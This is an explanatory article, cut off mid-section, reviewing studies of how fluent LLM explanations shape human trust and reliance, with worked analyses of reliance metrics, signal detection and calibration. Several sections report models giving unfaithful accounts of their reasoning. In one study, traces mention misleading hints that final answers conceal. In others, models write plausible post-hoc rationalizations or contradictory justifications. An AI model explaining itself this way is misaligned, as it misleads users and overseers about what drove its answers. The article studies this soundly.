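# Fluent AI explanations: how they affect human trust and how automated evaluation judges them

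## What does it mean to trust an explanation more than it deserves?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually explain their answers by giving reasons or setting out the steps that led to them. Models write these explanations fluently whether or not the answer is right. A reader who cannot check the answer often has only the explanation to help them decide whether to rely on it. Researchers therefore ask whether explanations improve people's decisions or mostly make people more willing to agree. Developers also want to know whether software can judge explanations well enough to replace human raters.

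A question on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges asks for the area under the curve x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. Of the four options, the correct one is A, π²/4 − 2. Suppose a model answers B, π²/4 + 2, with half a page of working. It correctly removes the eˣ with a symmetry trick and then integrates by parts, which is the right method. Near the end, it gives the integral of x sin x as −1 instead of 1, and this sign error changes the answer from A to B. The notation is standard, and the working ends by matching the result to option B. A reader who studied mathematics at school but could not solve this problem alone must now decide whether to accept B.

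The question comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The study asked high-school graduates to accept or reject AI answers to exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with the problems chosen so that half of the answers were wrong. The AI's answer to this question was actually correct. A second model listed the sign slip when asked for reasons why the answer might be incorrect.

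Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they can still be confidently wrong. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that, on a 21-question physics test, GPT-5.2 gave a confident wrong answer to one of the questions in every run. A student who hears that a chatbot gets 18 out of 21 right learns little about whether it is right on the question they are asking.

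### Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

The half page of working could have come about in several ways, and a reader often cannot tell which.

The explanation might be a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its answer. For the integral, Palod and colleagues printed the trace of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose traces are public. It contains a recheck of the symmetry trick, a full calculation, and several lines about formatting the final answer.

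The explanation might instead be a summary of the trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users in place of the raw text. Palod and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarize each trace in under 250 words, and its summary for the integral replaces the whole second half of the calculation with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". The sign error would have been in that half, so someone who read only the summary could not find it, however carefully they read.

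The explanation might instead be post-hoc, written by a model to justify an answer that is already fixed. For this type, Palod and colleagues gave a different model, DeepSeek V3, the question and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. V3 had not solved the problem and had no record of how R1 reached its answer.

A trace and the text that follows it can disclose different things, so it matters which one the reader sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 openly downloadable models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of those cases the trace contained words relating to the hint and the visible answer contained none. The reverse happened in 0.5%, and in 11.8% neither text mentioned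 the hint. Young counted keywords, and some of them ("pattern", "source", "consistent") are ordinary words that a long trace may contain anyway, so the exact share is uncertain. But for hints about illicitly obtained answers, where the keywords included "stolen" and "leaked", the share was higher, at 62.7%, and chance matches seem unlikely to account for much of that.

### Trust and reliance

Experiments distinguish between trust and reliance. Trust is a person's belief that the system is right or dependable. Researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. Palod and colleagues, for example, asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs." Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the system's answer. Accepting answer B is overreliance because B is wrong. Appropriate reliance means rejecting B and also accepting A if the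 model had given that answer instead, so a reader who rejects everything avoids overreliance but does not rely on the system appropriately.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude based on beliefs, and reliance as a behavior that need not follow from it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or may doubt it but use it anyway because they are even less sure of themselves. Someone facing an integral they cannot do is in a similar position to the second operator.

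Trust and reliance also diverge in studies of language models. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in an AI's answers about scholarly papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than they did with a plain interface, a medium-sized difference, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. This is good evidence that researchers cannot infer reliance from a trust questionnaire, though a null result from 26 people is only weak evidence that behavior stayed the same.

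Building on earlier work about the misuse and disuse of automation, Lee and See also argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, advising them to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

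### Plausible, faithful, useful

People call an explanation "good" for at least three reasons. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer. Usefulness is how much it measurably improves a reader's decisions or predictions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness and complained that researchers kept conflating them.

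An explanation for answer B can have any one of these three properties without the other two. Suppose the model chose B because a line in the prompt hinted at it, then wrote the smooth half page afterward to justify it. The explanation is plausible because it convinces the reader, but it lacks the other two properties, since the sign error in it had nothing to do with the model's choice and the reader accepts a wrong answer.

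If the model really did make the slip while calculating, and the reader gets the full trace, then the trace is faithful because it contains the error that produced B. But it is also a page of dense notation with digressions about formatting. A school-leaver cannot find the wrong sign in it, is not persuaded, and guesses.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful or persuasive. For example, a clumsy post-hoc text might support B by noting that the simplified curve stays below 0.6 over an interval about 1.57 wide. The area must then be less than 1, but B is about 4.47. The remark played no part in producing B and will persuade nobody that B is right, yet a reader who multiplies the two numbers will correctly reject the answer.

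Jacovi and Goldberg make this point with a similar imaginary system. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users do better with it because the nicer-looking highlights appear with the right answers, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works.

Not everyone would call an unfaithful explanation useful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, want explanations to help people make good decisions, but hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The disagreement is partly about what the reader wants to do with the explanation. A reader deciding whether to accept one answer needs only a cue that correlates with correctness, but one who wants to predict the model's next answer, or contest a decision in court, needs to know what drove the model's output.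 Jacovi and Goldberg themselves give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Models can also give plausible but unfaithful explanations when the prompt isn't designed to mislead them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in the response they print, it reasons correctly from the hemispheres the two places are in. They then swapped the places, so that the right answer became yes. The model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, and in the response they print for this version,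 it argues that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument is plausible on its own, but no single rule could have produced both.

Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the rate of this kind of contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. It was rare in the best models of early 2025 and more common in weaker ones. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these contradictions may occur because the two wordings lead the model to recall different facts, not because the model is justifying an answer it has already settled on.

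Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and that people rate plausibility instead. A study by Palod and colleagues supports this. They asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations, which came from a model that had not solved the problem, and for 56.5% of the traces, which came from the model that had.

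Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), 102 students rated the scientific accuracy of ChatGPT's answers against a sample solution. They preferred the sample solution on the easy and medium questions, but rated one of ChatGPT's answers just as highly on the hardest question, which most of them had not encountered before. Seeking high ratings like these may have a drawback, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for user-friendly text may make explanations more convincing but less faithful.

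### When trust is excessive

One decision cannot show whether a reader trusts an explanation too much. If the model had answered A, a reader persuaded by its tidy notation would have accepted a right answer for a bad reason. That reader would lack warranted trust, which *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Trust can be at an appropriate level without being warranted. The same problem could arise with the physics test, where the chatbots reached some right answers by flawed reasoning.

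A sensible overall level of trust is not enough either. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, but they add a separate requirement, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who accepts every second answer from a model that is right half the time matches the model's accuracy overall, but picks out the correct answers no better than chance. Similarly, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones, and has little to do with its average score.

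Testing for excessive trust requires comparing similar readers, with and without explanations, on many right and wrong answers. Trust is excessive when explanations make readers more likely to accept answers, or more confident in them, without making them correspondingly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 6 points. With a post-hoc explanation they accepted 74.0% and 58.0%, a gap of 16 points. Palod and colleagues describe such explanations as "persuasive but not informative", but these figures suggest they were somewhat informative, since most of the added acceptance fell on right answers. Overreliance also rose, by 3.8 points. That rise is too small to rely on, but if it is real, readers became better at telling right answers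 from wrong ones and also accepted more errors, so it is debatable whether their trust matched the answers' accuracy better. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does, which is much greater for a drug dose than for a practice exam.

An explanation can make readers too confident even when it doesn't change their decisions. A reader who would have accepted B anyway, but now feels certain of it, is less likely to ask a teacher. Greater confidence can also be deserved. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The sample is small, but similar gains in accuracy and confidence are roughly what deserved trust would look like.

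### People and automated raters

Both people and automated methods judge explanations. People either score the text or, as in the exam study, use it to help make decisions. The automated methods today are mostly LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a person.

Automated raters are attractive because human studies take time and money. Palod and colleagues needed 25 people for each of five conditions, at about 20 minutes and $3 to $5 per person. That comes to about 42 hours and up to $625 for 1,000 judgments. This is modest for one study, but a developer who changes a model or a prompt every week would have to recruit new participants each time. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, first had crowd workers rate how convincing wrong answers seemed before and after an explanation,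 then repeated the survey with three language models to cover more material. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used no human readers and collected 2,730 judgments from two models.

The other advantage of automated judges is repeatability. A person who rates the same text twice may be tired the second time, or may remember it. Lukassen and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next word every time, so a rerun should return almost the same score. But identical inputs can still yield different outputs, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

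Automated scores are cheap and repeatable, but they are useful only if they measure the right thing. If people's ratings capture plausibility, an automated judge that reproduced those ratings perfectly would also give high marks to the working behind answer B.

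## How do experiments measure excess trust?

Suppose 60 of 100 people accept an AI's answer when they see it alone, and 75 of another 100 accept it when they also see an explanation. The increase is desirable only if the answer was right. It may also have little to do with the explanation's content, since almost any block of text can make an answer look carefully considered. Researchers design experiments to separate these possibilities, then choose a measure to summarize people's responses, and either choice can change the conclusion.

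### Who sees what, and when

The simplest design randomly assigns people to see the answer alone or with an explanation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they differ by more than chance would produce, the explanation is the cause. Palod and colleagues used this design for their exam questions, but it cannot show how any one person would have decided without the explanation. Someone who accepts answer B to the integral may have been convinced by the working, or may have been ready to accept B anyway. Small groups can also differ by luck, because some people accept answers more readily than others.

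A staged design asks people for their own answer first, then shows them the model's answer and lets them revise. It comes from research on human advice-giving and is now the norm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used it. In one of these, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants classified each hotel review as genuine or fake, saw a text classifier's prediction, and could then change their answer. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction.

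Asking people to decide both before and after they see the AI's output shows who changed their mind, and in which direction. But Schemmer and colleagues showed the prediction and the highlighted words together, so they still had to compare two groups to find the effect of the explanation. A fuller version shows the prediction and the explanation one at a time and asks for a decision after each. Some people would change their minds just from looking again, so this version needs a control group that looks again without an explanation.

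Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice may also change how they treat it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, defend the practice, arguing that paid participants who see the advice immediately have little reason to think, which can make overreliance artificially high. But many people ask a chatbot before trying a problem themselves, and an experiment that shows the advice immediately may reflect their behavior better.

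The two designs can produce different rates of acceptance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases when the AI was right and about 20% when it was wrong. In the exam study, where most people gave no answer of their own, every group accepted more than 45% of the wrong answers. The design is probably only part of the reason, because the tasks and participants also differed (some people in the pooled datasets were dermatologists). Even so, acceptance rates from the two designs should not be compared directly.

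Neither design shows whether the content of an explanation is what persuades people. To test this, researchers can add a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no relevant information. For the integral, it might read: "The answer is B because applying the appropriate method of integration gives the value in option B." If this raises acceptance as much as half a page of working does, the mathematics is not what persuades people. The control can mislead if readers notice that the text is empty and rate the answer lower because of it, since the real explanation then looks more informative than it is. A good placebo therefore needs to match the real text in length and notation.

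As a related control, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues removed the reasons from some explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), leaving only a statement of confidence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." This isolates the effect of confident or hesitant wording. These statements had a median of 9 words, against 64 to 115 for the long explanations, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of length.

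### Which questions, and for what reward

If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who sees eight of its answers will on average see fewer than one mistake. Researchers therefore choose questions so that a fixed share of the answers is wrong. Palod and colleagues used four wrong answers out of eight, and Schemmer and colleagues used eight out of 16, although their classifier was right 86% of the time on ordinary reviews.

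A high share of wrong answers gives researchers enough errors to study, but it is unusual outside the laboratory. Accepting most of a chatbot's answers because chatbots are usually right may be sensible in daily life, yet the same habit can count as overreliance in an experiment. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants a general idea of how the classifier worked but no performance figures, so participants could not have known to expect so many errors. The rate of overreliance in such a study is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in daily life. Comparisons between groups are safer, since every group faces the same mix of right and wrong answers.

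Palod and colleagues also wanted questions that people could not check. Someone who can solve the integral doesn't need the explanation, and including such people would hide its effect. Their participants were high-school graduates, who could follow the notation but would struggle with the problems. In the answer-only group, participants who said they knew an answer immediately judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time. Those who said they could not solve the problem did so 46.7% of the time, about what guessing would give.

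The drawback is that people outside experiments can often check answers. An explanation might help them do so by naming a formula to look up or a step to redo, but a study that rules out checking cannot measure this benefit. Bo and colleagues partly allowed checking by using logic questions from the US law school admission test and photographs of jars of beans to count, which most people can reason about but cannot easily look up.

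Most of these studies pay for accuracy to give participants a reason to read. Palod and colleagues paid $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. Bo and colleagues paid $1.28 plus a bonus of up to 26 cents, but the average bonus was 7 cents, a weak incentive to study a law-school question. Paying equally for every correct judgment also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, whereas in most real decisions one of these mistakes is worse.

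### Trust ratings

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". The ratings on such a scale are usually averaged to give a trust score. The four ratings agreed closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement and normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.89), but this doesn't show that the scale predicts what people do.

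In this experiment, self-reported trust did not track behavior. Average trust was 4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, but among people whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice, the share who switched to it rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a closer link, with a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice, though the ratings still account for only about 18% of the variation in behavior.

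### Acceptance and switching

The basic behavioral measures are two rates:

H = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown

F = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance, or rejecting right answers. Some researchers report only how often people agree with the AI. This rate combines H and F, so it cannot distinguish accepting right answers from accepting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis found this measure in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed. Sixteen of the studies reported the accuracy of people's decisions, which has a similar weakness. If most of the advice is right, anything that makes people more likely to accept it will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at telling which advice to follow.

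A direct test is whether an explanation raises H more than it raises F. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) includes such a test. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = .387). People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

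Acceptance rates also count cases in which the AI had no influence. If a person decides that a review is fake and the AI agrees, the person "accepts" the advice without having relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the first answer matches the advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise treats such cases as uninformative about reliance. For the remaining cases, Schemmer and colleagues define two measures:

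Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker scores 1 on both. In the hotel study, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% with the highlighted words (p = .05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people more compliant.

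Without explanations, people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 71.9%) and to right advice 29.6% of the time. The high self-reliance therefore looks more like a general reluctance to switch than a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpret it. With explanations, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time. The gap between the two rates grew by about 7 points, but the paper's test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 6 points for that change. The highlighted words may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the experiment was too small to show it.

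Bo and colleagues combine the two measures by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A value of 1 means people switch to both equally often. In the hotel study, this ratio rose from about 1.05 to 1.27.

All of these measures need a first answer, so they don't suit a reader who has no idea how to do the integral. They also treat switching as all or nothing. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

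Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 600 beans, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant in a study by Bo and colleagues guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. Researchers also have to decide how much movement counts as reliance. In the same study, people relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials when any real movement toward it counted, but in only 32.7% when the threshold was adopting almost all of it. The weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was good, so researchers need to calculate it separately for good and bad advice.

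### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

An explanation can change how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, or how willing they are to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures these two effects separately.

It assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of being right. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The reader accepts any answer whose impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas,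 which assume that both sets of impressions are normally distributed with the same spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. The value of c is negative when the reader tends to accept answers and positive when the reader tends to reject them. The switching rates Berger and colleagues report, 34% and 20%, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. People were reluctant to switch from their own first answer to the AI's, and were only slightly better than chance at judging when to switch.

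The formulas don't work when someone accepts all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. This happens often when each person sees only four right answers and four wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds one half to the number accepted and one to the number shown. Four acceptances out of four then become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

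The same paper gives a formula for the best threshold, which makes it possible to say when people accept too much. The paper applies it to correcting errors. Rewritten for accepting answers, it advises accepting an answer when the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a right answer as from a wrong one, where

β = (share of wrong answers ÷ share of right answers) × (stakes for a wrong answer ÷ stakes for a right answer)

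The stakes for a wrong answer are the gain from rejecting it plus the loss from accepting it. For a right answer, they are the gain from accepting it plus the loss from rejecting it. With half the answers wrong and equal pay for every correct judgment, β is 1 and the best c is 0. If the model is right 90% of the time and the stakes are equal, β falls to 1/9, and a reader who is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones should accept nearly everything. If the stakes for a wrong answer are instead nine times those for a right one, β returns to 1. So the same acceptance rate may be excessive in one setting and too low in another.

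*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation. It compares people's payoffs with those of an ideal decision-maker facing the same task, and divides the shortfall into a part due to relying on the AI too often or too rarely and a part due to failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A warning label may correct how often people rely on the AI, but only better information can help them tell which answers are right.

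### Confidence and calibration

Accept-or-reject decisions discard information about how sure people are. Steyvers and colleagues instead asked participants for the probability that each of the model's answers was correct. This makes it possible to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

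Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 20 answers, of which 12 are right, and 60% confident in each of another 10, of which 6 are right. Confidence is 30 points above accuracy in the first bin and equal to it in the second, so the error is 20/30 × 0.30 + 10/30 × 0 = 0.20. The formula ignores direction, so an error of 0.20 could come from too much confidence or too little. A study of excess trust should therefore also report whether average confidence is above accuracy.

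A low calibration error also doesn't show discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, someone who gives every answer 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. The reader in the earlier example scores 0.5 if ties count as half, because both bins were 60% right.

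These measures apply to models as well as people. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which Steyvers and colleagues treated as the model's confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs. A large discrimination gap means that the model's internal probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than readers can from its text. Steyvers and colleagues found AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models and 0.59 to 0.60 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations.

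People's calibration error, like overreliance, depends on which questions are chosen. Steyvers and colleagues sampled questions fairly evenly across levels of model confidence, so participants probably saw more hard questions than they would in ordinary use. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the sampled questions correctly. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident even if no explanation had swayed them.

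### One experiment, several verdicts

The exam study by Palod and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of measure. One of its five groups saw only the answer. Three others also saw one each of the reasoning trace, its summary or a post-hoc explanation, and the last saw arguments for and against the answer. All participants got the same four problems, plus four drawn at random from a larger pool.

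The table gives the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers that Palod and colleagues report, along with their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. d′ and c follow from the acceptance rates. The last column shows what false trust would be if those rates stayed the same but the model were right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | False trust | False trust at 90% model accuracy |
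|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% | 7.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% | 7.1% |

For the trace, for example, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.54) is 0.10. Their difference is 0.57, and the negative of half their sum is −0.39.

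The reasoning trace produces the highest acceptance of right answers and the highest d′, while arguments for and against produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers and the lowest false trust. The post-hoc explanation has the highest overreliance, but its d′ is well above that of the answer alone. A researcher who looked only at wrong answers would therefore advise against showing an explanation that, by d′, is better than none.

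In Palod and colleagues' table, traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points compared with the answer alone and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This doesn't support their description of traces, as well as post-hoc explanations, as "persuasive but not informative". Both the summary and the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though the summary's effects were smaller. Palod and colleagues say that only the arguments for and against did both.

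In their introduction, Palod and colleagues write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their results it fell from 47.3% to 41.9% and 43.9%. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the answer-only group had the highest false trust and suggest that people with little knowledge could not judge a bare answer.

False trust also depends heavily on how often the model is right, so a figure for it means little without the model's accuracy. If people accepted answers at random, false trust would equal the model's error rate, which was 50% here. False trust in the trace condition was 41.9%, but it would be about 7% if the model were right 90% of the time and people judged its answers the same way.

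The values of c are negative in every condition, so people accepted more answers than was ideal for a task with half the answers wrong and equal pay for every correct judgment. But this barely lowered their accuracy. With a d′ of 0.57 and the best possible threshold, readers of the trace would have judged about 61% of answers correctly, against the 60.4% they achieved. Their main problem was difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model had been right 90% of the time and they had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have judged 72% correctly, while accepting everything would have given them 90%.

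Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Those who said yes accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, while those who said no accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was correct, and accepting an answer may have inclined them to call its explanation helpful. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the sense of understanding came before or after acceptance, or whether more convincing traces make people judge worse.

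These comparisons all use small samples, and Palod and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments (25 people judging four answers each), so its standard error is about 5 percentage points. The 95% margin for a difference between two groups is about 13 or 14 points. The increase in acceptance of right answers with traces could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 28 points, and the change in acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The 7.3-point fall in overreliance with arguments for and against and the smaller rise with post-hoc explanations are both well within the margin.

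Differences in d′ are just as uncertain. Each value has a standard error of about 0.18, so the largest improvement over the answer alone, 0.42 for traces, has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The difference of 0.03 between traces and the arguments for and against is negligible. Even pooled, the four kinds of explanation raise d′ by about 0.32 over the answer alone, with a standard error of 0.20. These results are compatible with explanations helping people discriminate quite a lot or not at all.

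These margins are too narrow because they treat every judgment as independent. Each participant contributes eight judgments, so a few very trusting people in a group of 25 can noticeably shift the acceptance rates. They distort d′ less, because someone who accepts everything raises both H and F. Bo and colleagues also had about 200 judgments per condition for each task, but collected them from about 100 people, which reduces the problem. An experiment like Palod's would need roughly 80 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a d′ improvement of 0.4, and more than 300 to have the same chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2.

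## Does fluent or confident wording raise trust when the content stays the same?

An editor could rewrite the half page of working for answer B without changing the mathematics. One version might begin with "Clearly", another with "It seems that", and a third might be twice as long, with a friendly opening line. All three would contain the same sign error, so if people accepted B more often after reading one version than another, the wording would be the cause. Psychologists studied effects like this long before chatbots existed, and some of their findings lead to predictions about AI explanations.

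### Predictions from psychology

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information, and people tend to treat ease as a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and psychologists have found many times that repetition makes people more likely to judge a statement true. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated this effect at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

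In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 people and found that a hard-to-read font did not improve answers to trick questions. Adam Alter and colleagues had reported an improvement in a 2007 study of 40 students, and suggested that the difficulty made them think harder. Given the pooled result, there is little reason to expect that clumsier AI explanations would make readers check them.

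If people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, a model's smooth prose should make them more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting an answer (c) would fall, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) would stay the same. But the effect may depend on contrast. Dechêne and colleagues found in 2009 that repeated statements seemed truer only when people saw them mixed with new ones. Chatbots write almost everything fluently, so fluency may influence people less if they read chatbot answers all day.

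The idea that an empty reason can persuade comes from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked people at a photocopier for permission to go first. With five pages to copy, 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, 93% when the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush. With 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush.

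That study had 120 people spread over six conditions, so each percentage comes from about 20 people. Valerie Folkes partly repeated it in 1985 and found that people did pay attention to the reason, agreeing less often if it was something the person asking could have controlled. The finding is therefore less certain than its fame suggests. If it applies to AI, an empty explanation should raise acceptance only when little is at stake. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a food recommendation app and got trust ratings similar to those for real explanations. They had only 30 people in three groups, too few to show that the two kinds work equally well.

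The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate their understanding of devices such as zippers and flush toilets, write out how one works, and then rate themselves again. The students' ratings fell after they wrote the explanation. Other researchers have found the same drop for government policies. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio found this drop again, but they failed to replicate the further claim that explaining a policy makes people's political views more moderate.

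A reader of the working for answer B might likewise feel they follow it until asked to redo the integration by parts. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people given explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions also felt they understood the model less well once the researchers tested their understanding. Experiments on the wording of chatbot answers usually measure trust, confidence or acceptance and don't ask readers to explain anything back, so they provide little evidence about this illusion of understanding.

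### Changing a few words

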